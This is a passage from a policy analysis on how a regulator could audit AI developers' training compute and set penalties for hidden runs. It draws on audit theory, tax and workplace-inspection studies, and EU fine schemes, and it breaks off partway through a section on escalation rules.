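No sample of declared records can reveal an undeclared chip. If a developer declares 100,000 chips and secretly trains on 10,000 others, an auditor could check all 36.5 million of its entries and find nothing wrong. The third part of Shavit's plan is therefore to track chips from the factory onwards. Checking serial numbers also helps, since a developer that has secretly sold a chip can't produce it for inspection. But nobody can be sure of finding the older chips already in circulation, which limits how small a training run the system could reliably detect.

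Tax offices have the same problem with income that only the taxpayer knows about. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on this problem with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and audited none of the others. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

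The audits found almost no tax evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had already reported to the authority, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. Being audited or receiving a threatening letter made people declare more self-reported income. Neither had an effect on income reported by third parties, because there was little left to correct.

Random audits do change behaviour, but third-party reports seem to prevent most cheating wherever they exist. For a regulator with a small budget, getting chip sellers and cloud companies to report their large customers may help more than a higher audit rate. The comparison with wages is inexact, because an employer reports the figure the tax office wants, while a chip seller can report only how many chips a developer bought. The regulator would still have to find out what the developer did with them, and random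 sampling is well suited to that.

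## Is it better to aim audits at the riskiest developers?

It is usually better to aim audits at the riskiest developers, because some have far more to gain from hiding a training run than others. A regulator that audits everyone at the same rate has to set the rate high enough to deter the most tempted developer, which wastes much of its effort on the rest. But developers can learn what attracts an audit and avoid doing it, and a regulator that checks only the developers it suspects learns nothing about the others. The evidence comes from economic theory, field studies of pollution and workplace inspections, and a computer simulation. There are no known cases of under-reported compute from which to learn which warning signs are reliable.

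### Warning signs

Warning signs can come from facts about the developer or from its report. The most useful fact about a developer is probably how many chips it has, because this limits how much it can train. A company with 20,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If it declares only 9 × 10²⁴ operations of training, it has accounted for less than 4% of that capacity, and the regulator can ask how it used the rest.

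Regulators can check a developer's declared chip count against its power use. Since 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, a developer that declares that many but pays for 30 megawatts would need to explain the difference. Past spending is a cruder sign of unreported training. If 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, a company that spent $200 million on cloud computing last year and reports no run of that size is unusual, though it may have spent the money serving customers.

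A reported total just below a threshold is suspicious because a small change in the counting method could have put it there. A large amount of computing that the developer attributes to research or customer service is also suspicious if there are no job logs to support the claim.

The signs are more informative together. A low reported total is believable from a company with 50 chips but worth checking if the company has 20,000. Shavit calculated that a year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 314 H100s, so the regulator could leave alone any owner with fewer than that, unless it also rents chips.

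### How often to check each report

Auditors enforcing a compute rule should check the low reports. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, calculate how often an auditor should check each possible report. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for which applicants must declare less than $2,000 in assets. A compute threshold gives developers a similar reason to report low compute use.

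In their model, each report earns a certain payoff if the auditor believes it. The auditor announces in advance how likely it is to check each report, and a check always exposes a lie but never harms an honest person. A liar can therefore expect

payoff of the report − audit probability × penalty

The auditor chooses a target payoff, the most that any lie should earn on average, and sets

audit probability = (payoff of the report − target payoff) ÷ penalty

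Every false report is then worth the same, so a liar gains nothing by switching to a different one.

Suppose a developer has extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP and needs approval above 10²⁶. A project is worth $100 million to the developer if it reports less than 10²⁵, $70 million if it reports between the two thresholds, and $40 million if it reports more than 10²⁶. The penalty for a false report is $300 million. For every developer to report truthfully, the target payoff has to be $40 million, because that is what the largest developers get for telling the truth.

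| Reported compute | Payoff if believed | Audit probability with a $40 million target | Audit probability with a $55 million target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁵ | $100 million | 20% | 15% |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | $70 million | 10% | 5% |
| Above 10²⁶ | $40 million | 0 | 0 |

If 60 of 100 developers are truly in the lowest group, 30 in the middle and 10 at the top, meeting the $40 million target takes 15 audits a year. Auditing all developers at a 20% rate would take 20. The number falls further if the regulator also knows who owns the chips. If 40 of the 60 smallest developers have too few chips to reach 10²⁵, the regulator can skip them and do only seven audits.

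With the higher target, a developer that lies earns $55 million on average. The middle developers still tell the truth, because honesty earns them $70 million, but all of the largest ones lie. Das and colleagues prove that people always split this way. Those who would earn more than the target by being honest tell the truth, and those who would earn less choose whichever false report pays best. A regulator that does slightly too few audits could therefore receive false reports from every developer above 10²⁶, the group a limit is meant for. By auditing the lowest reports slightly more often than the formula requires, the regulator could at least get these developers to claim the middle level, where they would still have some duties.

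At exactly 20% and 10%, the largest developers would do equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that people settle on whichever stable outcome is worst for the auditor. Even so, they prove that their method finds audit rates that come as close as the auditor likes to the best achievable result. There may be no best set of rates. In one of their examples, everyone lies if the audit probability is below a quarter and tells the truth if it is above a quarter, so whatever rate above a quarter the auditor picks, a slightly lower one that is still above a quarter would be better.

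They also show that an auditor with too small a budget can fail to deter any lying. In the compute example, a regulator that can afford only ten audits for 100 developers could end up with all 100 claiming to be below 10²⁵. Each would then have at most a 10% chance of an audit, which isn't enough to make any of them change its report. Lying becomes safer as more developers do it, because the same ten audits are spread over more liars.

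Tolerating lies can even be the auditor's best policy. In the simulations, if nearly everyone truly qualifies for the best treatment and audits are expensive, the auditor does better by believing everyone. That may be sensible for benefit payments, but it is hard to accept for a compute limit, because a single hidden training run could be the one the limit was meant to prevent.

Real audits also make mistakes. If they detect only 80% of lies, the first set of rates rises to 25% and 12.5%. If they also wrongly penalise 3% of the honest developers they check, an honest developer with a low total can expect to lose $2.25 million a year. The largest honest developers lose nothing, because the regulator doesn't audit them. This improves their incentive to tell the truth but puts the burden of false findings on smaller companies.

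### Ten developers instead of a crowd

A regulator might expect to do better by waiting to see the reports before it sets its audit rates. If surprisingly few developers report more than 10²⁶, for example, it could audit more of the low reports. Das and colleagues find that adapting in this way adds nothing, provided that the penalty does not rise proportionally faster than the payoff from a report. (This applies to a regulator that can pay for as many audits as it wants. If the number of audits is fixed, the rates necessarily depend on how many developers give each report.)

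The result assumes a population so large that one person's report has no visible effect on the overall pattern of reports. Suppose a regulator of thousands of developers threatened to audit everyone if too few admitted to a large training run, and nobody otherwise. Each developer would lie, because it would expect its own lie not to change the pattern.

With ten developers, the same threat could work. If chip records show that two of them trained above 10²⁶ and only one reports it, the regulator knows that somebody has lied and can audit the other nine. Each large developer would then expect to be audited if it lied, and if both told the truth, the regulator would not need to audit anyone. But the regulator has to know how many large runs to expect. If a developer postponed its run for commercial reasons, the regulator would end up auditing nine honest companies.

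The formula's other assumptions fail too. It requires the regulator to know what each report is worth. With so few developers, one unusual company can make an average misleading, and developers at the same level may gain very different amounts from the same false report. Das and colleagues leave small populations and unreliable audits to future research, so their formula is better treated as a starting point than as a schedule for a regulator to use in practice.

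### What happened when inspectors chose

Inspectors in Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution, used their judgement to choose which plants to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's regulator to double the inspection rate for a random group of plants, and the extra inspections were also assigned at random. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network, 481 of the 960 plants in the sample received the extra inspections. Each of the 481 was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter.

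The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections the inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

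That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison of the two policies. Still, the inspectors achieved this with poor information about how much each plant polluted. A new AI regulator would have even less information, because it would have no records of past inspections and no visible sign of violations comparable to smoke.

Workplace inspections in the United States are better evidence on how to choose whom to audit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. One OSHA programme selected workplaces at random from a list of those with high injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Using machine learning,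 the paper estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

OSHA was already targeting its inspections, so the gain came from targeting them better. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), a summary by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, points out that a workplace with a bad record is not necessarily dangerous today. Similarly, an AI developer's chip holdings this year may be a better guide to its current risk than its spending two years ago.

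But an AI regulator could not copy the method. The researchers had about 16,000 cases in their random sample, whereas a compute regulator might have ten developers and no confirmed violations. It would have to rely on simple comparisons, such as checking the training a developer declares against the capacity of its chips. These are at least easier to explain to a developer that objects than the output of a machine-learning model, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's lack of transparency is a concern.

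Compute audits would also have to deter developers that are not audited, and the threat of an OSHA inspection apparently did not have that effect on workplaces. Workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. Inspections improved safety, but Johnson and colleagues found that among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. This may be because OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list. A regulator that wants to deter false reports has to let developers know they might be audited, which also gives them a reason to find out how it chooses whom to audit.

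### Getting round the criteria

A developer that knows the criteria for audits can rent chips through several companies, or spread its spending so that no single contract stands out. If the regulator concentrates on totals just below 10²⁵, a developer can report a lower one. Under Das and colleagues' formula, the regulator should audit all reported totals below the threshold at the same rate if they bring the same exemption. There is still a case for checking reports just below the threshold a little more often, because a developer that used 1.05 × 10²⁵ needs only a slightly favourable count to get under it, while one that used 5 × 10²⁵ has to explain months of unreported chip time.

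OSHA's experience suggests that a regulator can make its criteria hard to exploit. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of an unusual number of workplaces just below the cut-off, which would be expected if employers had been understating their injuries to avoid inspection. OSHA changed the cut-offs almost every year and applied them to injury rates from two years earlier, so an employer could not easily tell which figure would be low enough. One cut-off fell from 14 injuries per 100 workers in 2002 to 11 in 2008. OSHA also compared a random sample of reports with employers' own injury logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. A compute regulator could likewise publish the factors it considers without publishing the exact cut-offs.

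A predictable schedule is easier to exploit. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a fairness measure for its AI system twelve times and can overstate it by five percentage points. They tested five audit policies, including regular audits, randomly chosen dates and a policy that audits every later report after a suspicious result. All five caught a company that overstated the measure in every report. None caught a company that told the truth whenever an audit was due and overstated the measure the rest of the time, because the audits never produced a suspicious result.

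The simulated company knew the whole schedule in advance, including the dates that were meant to be random, so the result is a worst case. Burnat and Davidson expect that the company would no longer be certain to escape if the dates were kept secret, but they did not test this.

Their simulated company also exploited the margin of error that the auditor allowed. Basing its figure on 100 people instead of 1,000 widened that margin from about 3 points to 10, so a five-point overstatement passed. Only a policy with a minimum sample size caught it. A developer with poor utilisation logs could similarly benefit from uncertainty about its compute. A regulator could respond by treating missing logs as a reason for an audit, or by requiring a minimum standard of records from every developer.

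### Developers the regulator never looks at

Past findings can mislead a regulator about where to audit next. Suppose that 10% of developers in each of two large groups cheat, and the regulator audits 90 developers in one group and 10 in the other. It will find about nine violations in the first group and one in the second. If it then audits more developers in the first group, it will find even more violations there and appear to have been right. Comparing violations per audit avoids this error, but only if the regulator audits enough developers in both groups.

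An audit can also change the data that the regulator uses to choose whom to audit next. Johnson and colleagues note that an inspection might lead an employer to record injuries more fully, or to under-report them so that inspectors don't return. A developer that improves its compute records after an audit might likewise declare more training and look riskier.

Targeting audits by self-reported figures has a related problem, because it directs them at candid companies. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a post by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, says that selecting by injury rate sent OSHA to many fully compliant firms while missing firms whose low rates came from inaccurate reports. If a compute regulator audits developers according to the chips they declare, developers have a reason to declare fewer. Getting the number from chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity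 suppliers would be safer.

Small and new developers are the easiest to miss. A new company has no past spending or audit record, and one that rents its chips may not appear in a register of owners. For most of the period, OSHA's survey covered only workplaces with at least 40 employees, although smaller employers are less likely to report injuries, according to research that Johnson and colleagues cite. A compute regulator that watches only the best-known laboratories would similarly overlook lesser-known developers. A company with 1,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year, might have no public profile.

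### A random share for everyone

The usual remedy is to give every developer some chance of a random audit and to audit those that look risky more often. OSHA did something similar when it ranked workplaces by reported injuries, inspected a random selection of those at the top, and separately checked a random sample of reports. It also listed for inspection some workplaces that reported very few injuries or did not respond to its survey. A compute regulator could likewise check some companies that own many chips but report little or no training.

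Suppose three of ten developers could each gain $150 million by hiding a run and the other seven could each gain $30 million. With a penalty of $300 million, a detection rate of 0.8 and a false finding rate of 0.03, the regulator has to audit each of the first three with a probability of 65% and each of the others with a probability of 13% to deter hiding.

| | Same rate for everyone | Higher rate for the three riskiest |
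|---|---|---|
| Audits per year | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Cost at $2 million per audit | $13 million | $5.7 million |
| Expected wrongful penalty per year, three riskiest developers | $5.8 million each | $5.8 million each |
| Expected wrongful penalty per year, other developers | $5.8 million each | $1.2 million each |

The mixed scheme deters all ten developers for less than half the cost and spares the smaller ones most of the wrongful penalties. But it relies on the regulator putting each developer in the right group. If the regulator mistakes a developer with $150 million to gain for one with $30 million, it will audit that developer at 13%, and the expected penalty of about $30 million will not deter it. To guard against this, the regulator would have to return to the uniform policy of auditing everyone at 65%.

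A small share of random audits therefore cannot make up for bad targeting. It deters developers with little to gain, and over time it may show that the regulator has put a developer in the wrong group. But if seven developers each face a 13% chance of a random audit each year, the regulator would do only about one a year and would find such mistakes very slowly.

The regulator could learn faster by sampling every company's chip logs, which would also give it some chance each year of detecting violations by newcomers. It could then use the warning signs to decide which companies get the expensive part of an audit, such as site visits, staff interviews and a full reconstruction of their training runs. This would work only if new developers were on the register, so chip sellers and cloud companies would have to report customers who buy or rent more than some fairly low number of chips, perhaps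 Shavit's 314.

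## Should penalties rise faster than the compute hidden?

Penalties should rise with the amount of compute a developer hides, but they usually don't need to rise faster than that amount. A convex penalty, which grows faster than the hidden compute, is necessary only if developers gain disproportionately from very large runs or if those runs are harder to catch. It can also limit the damage when a regulator has underestimated what developers stand to gain. These conclusions come from economic theory and hypothetical figures. EU rules on car emissions and fishing include graduated penalties, but no regulator has applied them to training compute.

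### Flat, proportional and convex fines

Suppose a developer can hide a training run of 1.5, 3 or 10 times the limit, and the run is worth $20 million for each multiple of the limit. The regulator has a 25% chance of auditing the developer and catches a hidden run in 80% of audits, so a developer that hides a run pays one-fifth of the fine on average. The three fines in the table are equal for a run of three times the limit.

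| Size of hidden run | Gain | Flat fine | Proportional fine ($100 million × size) | Quadratic fine ($33.3 million × size²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the limit | $30 million | $300 million | $150 million | $75 million |
| 3 times | $60 million | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 10 times | $200 million | $300 million | $1 billion | $3.3 billion |

Under the flat fine, the developer's expected fine is $60 million at every size. It would lose $30 million on average by hiding the smallest run but gain $140 million by hiding the largest. The quadratic fine easily deters the largest run but not the smallest, for which the expected fine is only $15 million, half of what the run is worth. The proportional fine cancels the gain at every size.

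A flat fine gives a developer already over the limit no reason to stop there. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published 1970) illustrates this with a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. Stigler concluded that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net gain than a smaller one.

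A flat fine of $1 billion would deter all three runs, because the expected loss would be $200 million. But it would be more than six times the fine needed to deter the smallest run, and a developer wrongly found guilty would have to pay it too. It also works only if the regulator has estimated the gain correctly. If each multiple of the limit is worth $50 million, the largest run brings in $500 million, so the developer will hide that run.

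The proportional fine fails in that case too, since the expected fine for the largest run is also only $200 million. The quadratic fine limits how far the developer exceeds the limit but doesn't deter it completely. In millions of dollars, the developer's expected profit is 50x − 33.3x² ÷ 5, where x is the size of the run in multiples of the limit. This is highest at x = 3.75. Beyond that point, more compute adds more to the expected fine than to the gain, so the developer breaks the limit by much less than it otherwise would.

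*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) reaches a similar result. It finds that sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm when offenders can choose between several harmful acts, because a steeper scale steers those who will offend anyway towards the less harmful ones. This result assumes that offenders are equally likely to be caught for every act. If the authorities can target each act separately, the best sanctions are the same for every act. Compute audits fall between these two cases, because an auditor who samples chip records is looking for hidden runs of every size at once but is more likely to find a large one.

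### The penalty each run requires

If audits never punish honest developers, the deterrence condition is a × d × F ≥ G. The gain and the detection rate can both depend on the amount of compute the developer hides, x, so the penalty has to satisfy

F(x) ≥ G(x) ÷ (a × d(x))

If the gain is proportional to compute and the detection rate is the same for every run, the required penalty is also proportional to compute. More generally, if the gain grows with compute x as xᵐ and the detection rate as xⁿ, the required penalty grows as xᵐ⁻ⁿ. It rises faster than compute only if m − n is greater than 1. This requires the gain to grow faster than compute, the detection rate to fall as runs get larger, or both. If larger runs are easier to catch, the higher detection rate can partly or completely offset a fast-growing gain.

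The next table gives the smallest penalty that would deter each run under four assumptions, with an audit probability of 0.25 throughout.

| Size of hidden run | Proportional gain, d = 0.8 | Proportional gain, large runs easier to catch | Gain grows as x¹·⁵, d = 0.8 | Proportional gain, but d falls to 0.1 for the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the limit | $150 million | $265 million | $184 million | $150 million |
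| 3 times | $300 million | $341 million | $520 million | $300 million |
| 10 times | $1 billion | $813 million | $3.2 billion | $8 billion |

The second column of penalties assumes a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and a company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation. The auditor draws 50 of the year's chip records at random and recognises any false one. A run of 1.5 times the limit takes up 1.2% of the records, so the auditor has a 45% chance of finding it, compared with more than 98% for a run of ten times the limit. The largest run uses almost seven times as much compute as the smallest but requires only about three times the penalty.

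A simple schedule would meet these requirements by charging $180 million for hiding a run, plus $65 million for each multiple of the limit. This would deter any hidden run between one and ten times the limit. The fixed charge makes up for the lower chance of catching small runs, and the part that rises with size gives a developer who hides a run some reason to keep it smaller.

Large runs are probably easier to catch in practice, since they need more chips, electricity and staff. Stigler also expected the authorities to pursue larger offences more tenaciously. He observed that public punishments for property crime don't rise in proportion to the value stolen, partly because owners of valuable property pay for guards and other precautions. Cloud companies that have to report their largest customers could play a similar role.

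The exception is a developer that changes its method of hiding as the run grows. It might do a small run on declared chips under a false label, but build a secret site for a large one. The detection rate could fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which would raise the required penalty to $8 billion. Finding the site, or making it harder to buy chips for it, would work better than a steeper fine, which few companies could pay.

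It is less clear whether the gain grows faster than compute. A developer pays for every additional operation, but each one tends to improve the model less than the last. If the extra compute takes a model past all its rivals, though, the developer could win a large part of the market at once. The gain would then jump at an amount of compute that depends on what competitors have built, and no smooth formula would fit it well.

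### When harm rises faster than the gain

A legislature might want penalties to rise faster than the hidden compute because of the harm a large run could cause, whatever the developer gains from it. Stigler assumed that when a thief steals $1,000 instead of $500, the harm more than doubles. Harm could also grow faster than compute if very large training runs produce dangerous abilities that no number of smaller models would have. Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models bring greater risks because people can misuse their abilities and because more people rely on them. But they consider compute an even cruder proxy for risk than for capability, so legislatures would have little basis for choosing between a fine that doubles and one that quadruples when the hidden compute doubles.

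A fine based on harm can be much larger than one based on the developer's gain. Suppose a run of ten times the limit earns its developer $200 million but would cause $5 billion of harm on average. If the developer expects to pay only a fifth of any fine, a $1 billion fine is enough to remove the gain, while a fine based on the harm would be $25 billion. The extra $24 billion would add deterrence only if the developer stood to gain more than the regulator thought.

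Even then, a steeper penalty might not matter, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer can pay at most $1 billion, the quadratic fine stops rising at about 5.5 times the limit. Beyond that point, where runs are most dangerous, using more compute doesn't increase the fine. The regulator could still fine large violations more than small ones by lowering the fines for small ones, but then it would deter fewer small violations.

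*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models people who choose how much of a harmful activity to engage in. The authorities monitor every level of the activity at the same rate but can vary how often they prosecute and how severely they punish. For less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal. For more harmful acts, it can be right for the penalty to rise either faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on the cost of monitoring compared with the cost of prosecution and punishment. This result supports some leniency towards small overruns, but no general rule that penalties should rise ever more steeply for large ones.

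### Splitting a violation

Under a convex fine, a developer pays less by splitting a violation into parts. With the quadratic fine, one hidden run of three times the limit costs $300 million, but two runs of half that size cost $75 million each, or $150 million in total. Splitting the same compute into ten equal runs would reduce the total to $30 million and put each run under the limit. A proportional fine is $300 million however the developer splits the compute.

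The regulator can prevent this by adding violations together. It could total all the undeclared compute used for one model, and all the runs a developer hid within, say, two years. Stigler noted that someone who commits n offences, each with probability p of detection, will be caught at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each run has a 20% chance of detection, a developer that hides two has a 36% chance of being caught. If finding one run always leads investigators to the other, and the regulator fines the total, splitting raises the developer's expected fine from $60 million for a single run to 0.36 × $300 million, or $108 million.

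The EU's fines for carmakers used a yearly total of this kind. According to the European Parliament, a manufacturer whose new cars exceeded its carbon dioxide target between 2012 and 2018 owed €5 per car for the first gram per kilometre, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A manufacturer 10 grams over the target therefore owed €710 per car, compared with €5 for one that was 1 gram over. The fine depended on the average emissions of all the cars the manufacturer registered that year, so spreading the excess over several models would not reduce it. From 2019 the fine was €95 for every gram, which made it proportional to the excess.

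Adding up training compute is harder when separate companies do the work. Under the EU's AI guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If a compute limit relied on that test alone, three companies in turn could each add 30% to the training compute of the model they received, bringing the total to about 2.2 times the original. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the model's whole training history, whoever carried it out.

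### Measurement error

The regulator's reading of a run will rarely match the developer's exactly, even if the developer is honest. Suppose the errors average zero, fall equally often on either side, and the regulator fines only readings above the declared figure. A quadratic fine of k times the squared gap then costs an honest developer, for each audit,

expected fine = k × variance ÷ 2

The variance is the average squared error, and half of it comes from readings that are too high. The next table compares this cost with that of the other two fines, assuming the errors are normally distributed and the regulator allows no margin for error.

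| Standard deviation of the error | Flat fine | Proportional fine | Quadratic fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 times the limit | $150 million | $6 million | $0.4 million |
| 0.3 times | $150 million | $12 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 times | $150 million | $120 million | $150 million |

For small errors, honest developers pay far less under the quadratic fine than under the others. This is a better argument for it than anything in the required-penalty formula. But the fine quadruples when the error doubles. An error of 30% on a run at the limit costs the developer $1.5 million per audit, while the same percentage error on a declared and approved run of ten times the limit costs $150 million. The burden therefore falls on companies that got permission for very large runs and reported them accurately.

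Errors also don't always average zero. Erben and colleagues discuss chips that do 16-bit training and 8-bit inference at the same time, where usage readings can't separate the two. They recommend using the chip's peak 8-bit speed in the calculation, although this may overstate the total. That is reasonable for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a fine based on such a figure would punish some developers for sharing chips between jobs. Honest developers would probably stay well below the limit to avoid this, and so give up useful, legal training.

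### Tolerance bands and declared uncertainty

A tolerance band exempts gaps between declared and estimated compute from fines, up to a set size. If the standard deviation of the error is 15% of the declared figure, a 30% band reduces the share of honest developers who would face a fine from half to about 2%. A wider band protects more of them but allows more cheating. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two usual ways of estimating compute differed by at most a factor of two. A band that wide would cover nearly all honest disagreements, but it would also let a developer declare 0.95 times the limit and use 1.9 times the limit.

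The band should therefore apply only to runs the developer has declared, because a missing run, however small, is not a measurement error.

The regulator also has to decide how to fine a developer whose reading falls just outside the band. If it fines the whole gap as soon as the reading leaves the band, a tiny difference in the reading can cost the developer millions. Fining only the part outside the band avoids this jump, but it lets every developer treat the band as extra allowance. EU fishing rules suggest another approach. When a country exceeds its fishing quota, the European Commission deducts the excess from its later quotas, multiplied by a factor that can make the deduction larger than the excess. For an excess of up to 100 tonnes, the basic factor is 1, so the country gives back only the excess. A regulator that gave developers yearly compute allowances could deduct small overruns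 from later allowances in the same way.

A developer could also declare its uncertainty in advance, in return for protection from fines if the true figure falls within the stated range. This safe harbour would encourage very wide ranges unless the regulator counted the top of the range against the limit. For a developer that declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus or minus 20%, the top is 1.08 × 10²⁵, so under a limit of 10²⁵ it would have to train a smaller model or measure its compute more accurately. The safe harbour would therefore reward good records, unlike a simple tolerance band, which treats careful and careless developers alike.

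### Just below the threshold

Many developers may report totals just below a threshold without lying. People and companies respond to thresholds elsewhere. In France, where many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, far more firms have 49 employees than 50. In the United States, self-employed people's declared incomes cluster around the level at which a tax credit for low earners first reaches its maximum. Employees' incomes, which their employers report, do not cluster there, so some of the self-employed are probably adjusting their reports rather than their work. But workplaces did not cluster below an OSHA injury cut-off that employers could not predict.

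Compute differs from company size, as Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Companies generally want to grow, but they would like to use less compute anyway because it is an expense. He argues that thresholds give them one more reason to do so. His examples include a model from Cohere, an AI company, that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Heim and Koessler are less worried, because with a given training method, a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable and less risky model. They regard better methods as gradual progress rather than evasion.

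Both arguments imply that a total just below the limit is weak evidence of cheating. A developer that cuts a planned run from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has complied with a limit of 10²⁵. But another developer can report the same figure by using a favourable utilisation estimate, and a regulator could tell the difference only from its chip records. If only a handful of companies train models of this size, the regulator also can't look for clusters as tax economists do with thousands or millions of returns.

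The design of the rule affects how tempting it is to underreport compute. If every duty begins at a single threshold, a developer just above it can avoid them all by reporting 5% less. Phasing duties in gradually would make hiding the last few per cent less valuable. This doesn't help with a hard limit, which either permits the developer to train the model or forbids it.

### Penalties other than fines

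Taking the model away is the most direct alternative to a fine. The European Commission can require a developer to recall a model from the market. The developer then loses the model's future sales, so the penalty grows with the model's value without the regulator needing to estimate G. But the developer keeps what it earned before the recall, and it may have used the model privately. If it published the parameters, other people will have copies that nobody can recall.

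A regulator could also suspend a developer's large training runs for a period that depends on how much compute it hid, such as one month for each multiple of the limit. If competitors kept scaling up their runs, the developer's loss would rise faster than the length of the suspension. At the recent growth rate of four to five times a year, rivals' largest runs would grow by 40% to 50% during a three-month suspension but would more than triple during a ten-month one. A mistaken suspension could ruin an honest company, so the regulator should confirm the violation first.

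If the regulator deducts hidden compute from a developer's later allowance, it doesn't have to put a money value on the violation, but the deductions have to be large. If only one hidden run in five leads to a sanction, a developer that hides one unit of compute should lose at least five when it is caught, assuming compute is worth as much to it in the year of the deduction as in the year of the violation. The fishing rules' basic factor of 1, which deducts an amount equal to the overrun, would be enough only if the regulator noticed every overrun.

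Cutting off developers' access to chips would immediately stop those that rent them, but those that own their chips could keep training and would suffer only when they wanted to expand. They might then buy more chips through intermediaries and move their training to undeclared hardware, where the regulator is least likely to find it.

Fines based on turnover scale with the size of the company rather than the violation. If a regulator always imposed the same percentage, a company would pay the same fine however much compute it hid. Under daily fines, hiding a small run for a year could cost more than hiding an enormous one for a month.

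A fine per chip per day of undeclared training would solve this problem. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes one H100 about 293,000 days, or 10,000 H100s about 29 days. At $342 per chip per day, the fine for 10²⁵ FLOP would be about $100 million, and it would rise in proportion to the compute. An inspector could calculate it from the number of chips and the dates, without having to determine utilisation.

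## Do escalation rules get more compliance from the same number of audits?

Escalation rules can get more compliance from the same number of audits if fines are capped too low to deter cheating by themselves. Under an escalation rule, a developer that gets caught pays a fine and also loses its lenient treatment. Escalation is least useful against a single very profitable violation, which is the kind a compute limit most needs to prevent. No regulator has tried it on training compute, so the case for it relies on theory, a laboratory experiment and a study of air-pollution enforcement.

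### Harrington's two groups

In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) tried to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules that regulators hardly enforced. Heyes (2000) repeats one of Harrington's examples in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the field. Connecticut issued about 800 violation notices in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, which averaged $221. Firms still seemed to comply most of the time, though official compliance figures were unreliable. Heyes cites a 1979 government report estimating that only 3% of the polluters listed as fully compliant with air-pollution limits really were.

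In Harrington's explanation, regulators divide firms into a light group, which they rarely inspect, and a strict group, which they inspect often. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back. Firms in the strict group therefore have reason to comply both to avoid the fine and to get a chance to leave the group.

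For a compute rule, let a₁ and a₂ be the audit probabilities in the light and strict groups, F₁ and F₂ the penalties, u the chance that a clean audit returns a developer to the light group, and r the developer's yearly discount rate. (At a discount rate of 10%, $110 million next year is worth $100 million today.) Suppose that audits never punish honest developers, and that a developer hides a run every year it is in the light group but reports truthfully in the strict one. The values of being in each group, V₁ and V₂, are then

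V₁ = G − a₁ × d × F₁ + [(1 − a₁ × d) × V₁ + a₁ × d × V₂] ÷ (1 + r)

V₂ = [(1 − a₂ × u) × V₂ + a₂ × u × V₁] ÷ (1 + r)

Each value is this year's expected profit from hiding, which is zero in the strict group, plus the discounted value of wherever the developer will be next year. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the value of being in the light group instead of the strict one:

V₁ − V₂ = (1 + r) × (G − a₁ × d × F₁) ÷ (r + a₁ × d + a₂ × u)

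A developer in the strict group does at least as well by telling the truth if

a₂ × d × [F₂ + u × (V₁ − V₂) ÷ (1 + r)] ≥ G

This is the earlier deterrence condition, except that the penalty also includes the value of the chance to leave the strict group, which a developer loses if an audit catches it. Economists call this effect leverage.

### Leverage under a capped fine

Suppose the law caps fines at $50 million. In the running example, a hidden run is worth $60 million and an audit catches it with probability 0.8. Even if the regulator audited every developer every year, the expected fine for hiding a run would be only $40 million, so a developer would still hide it.

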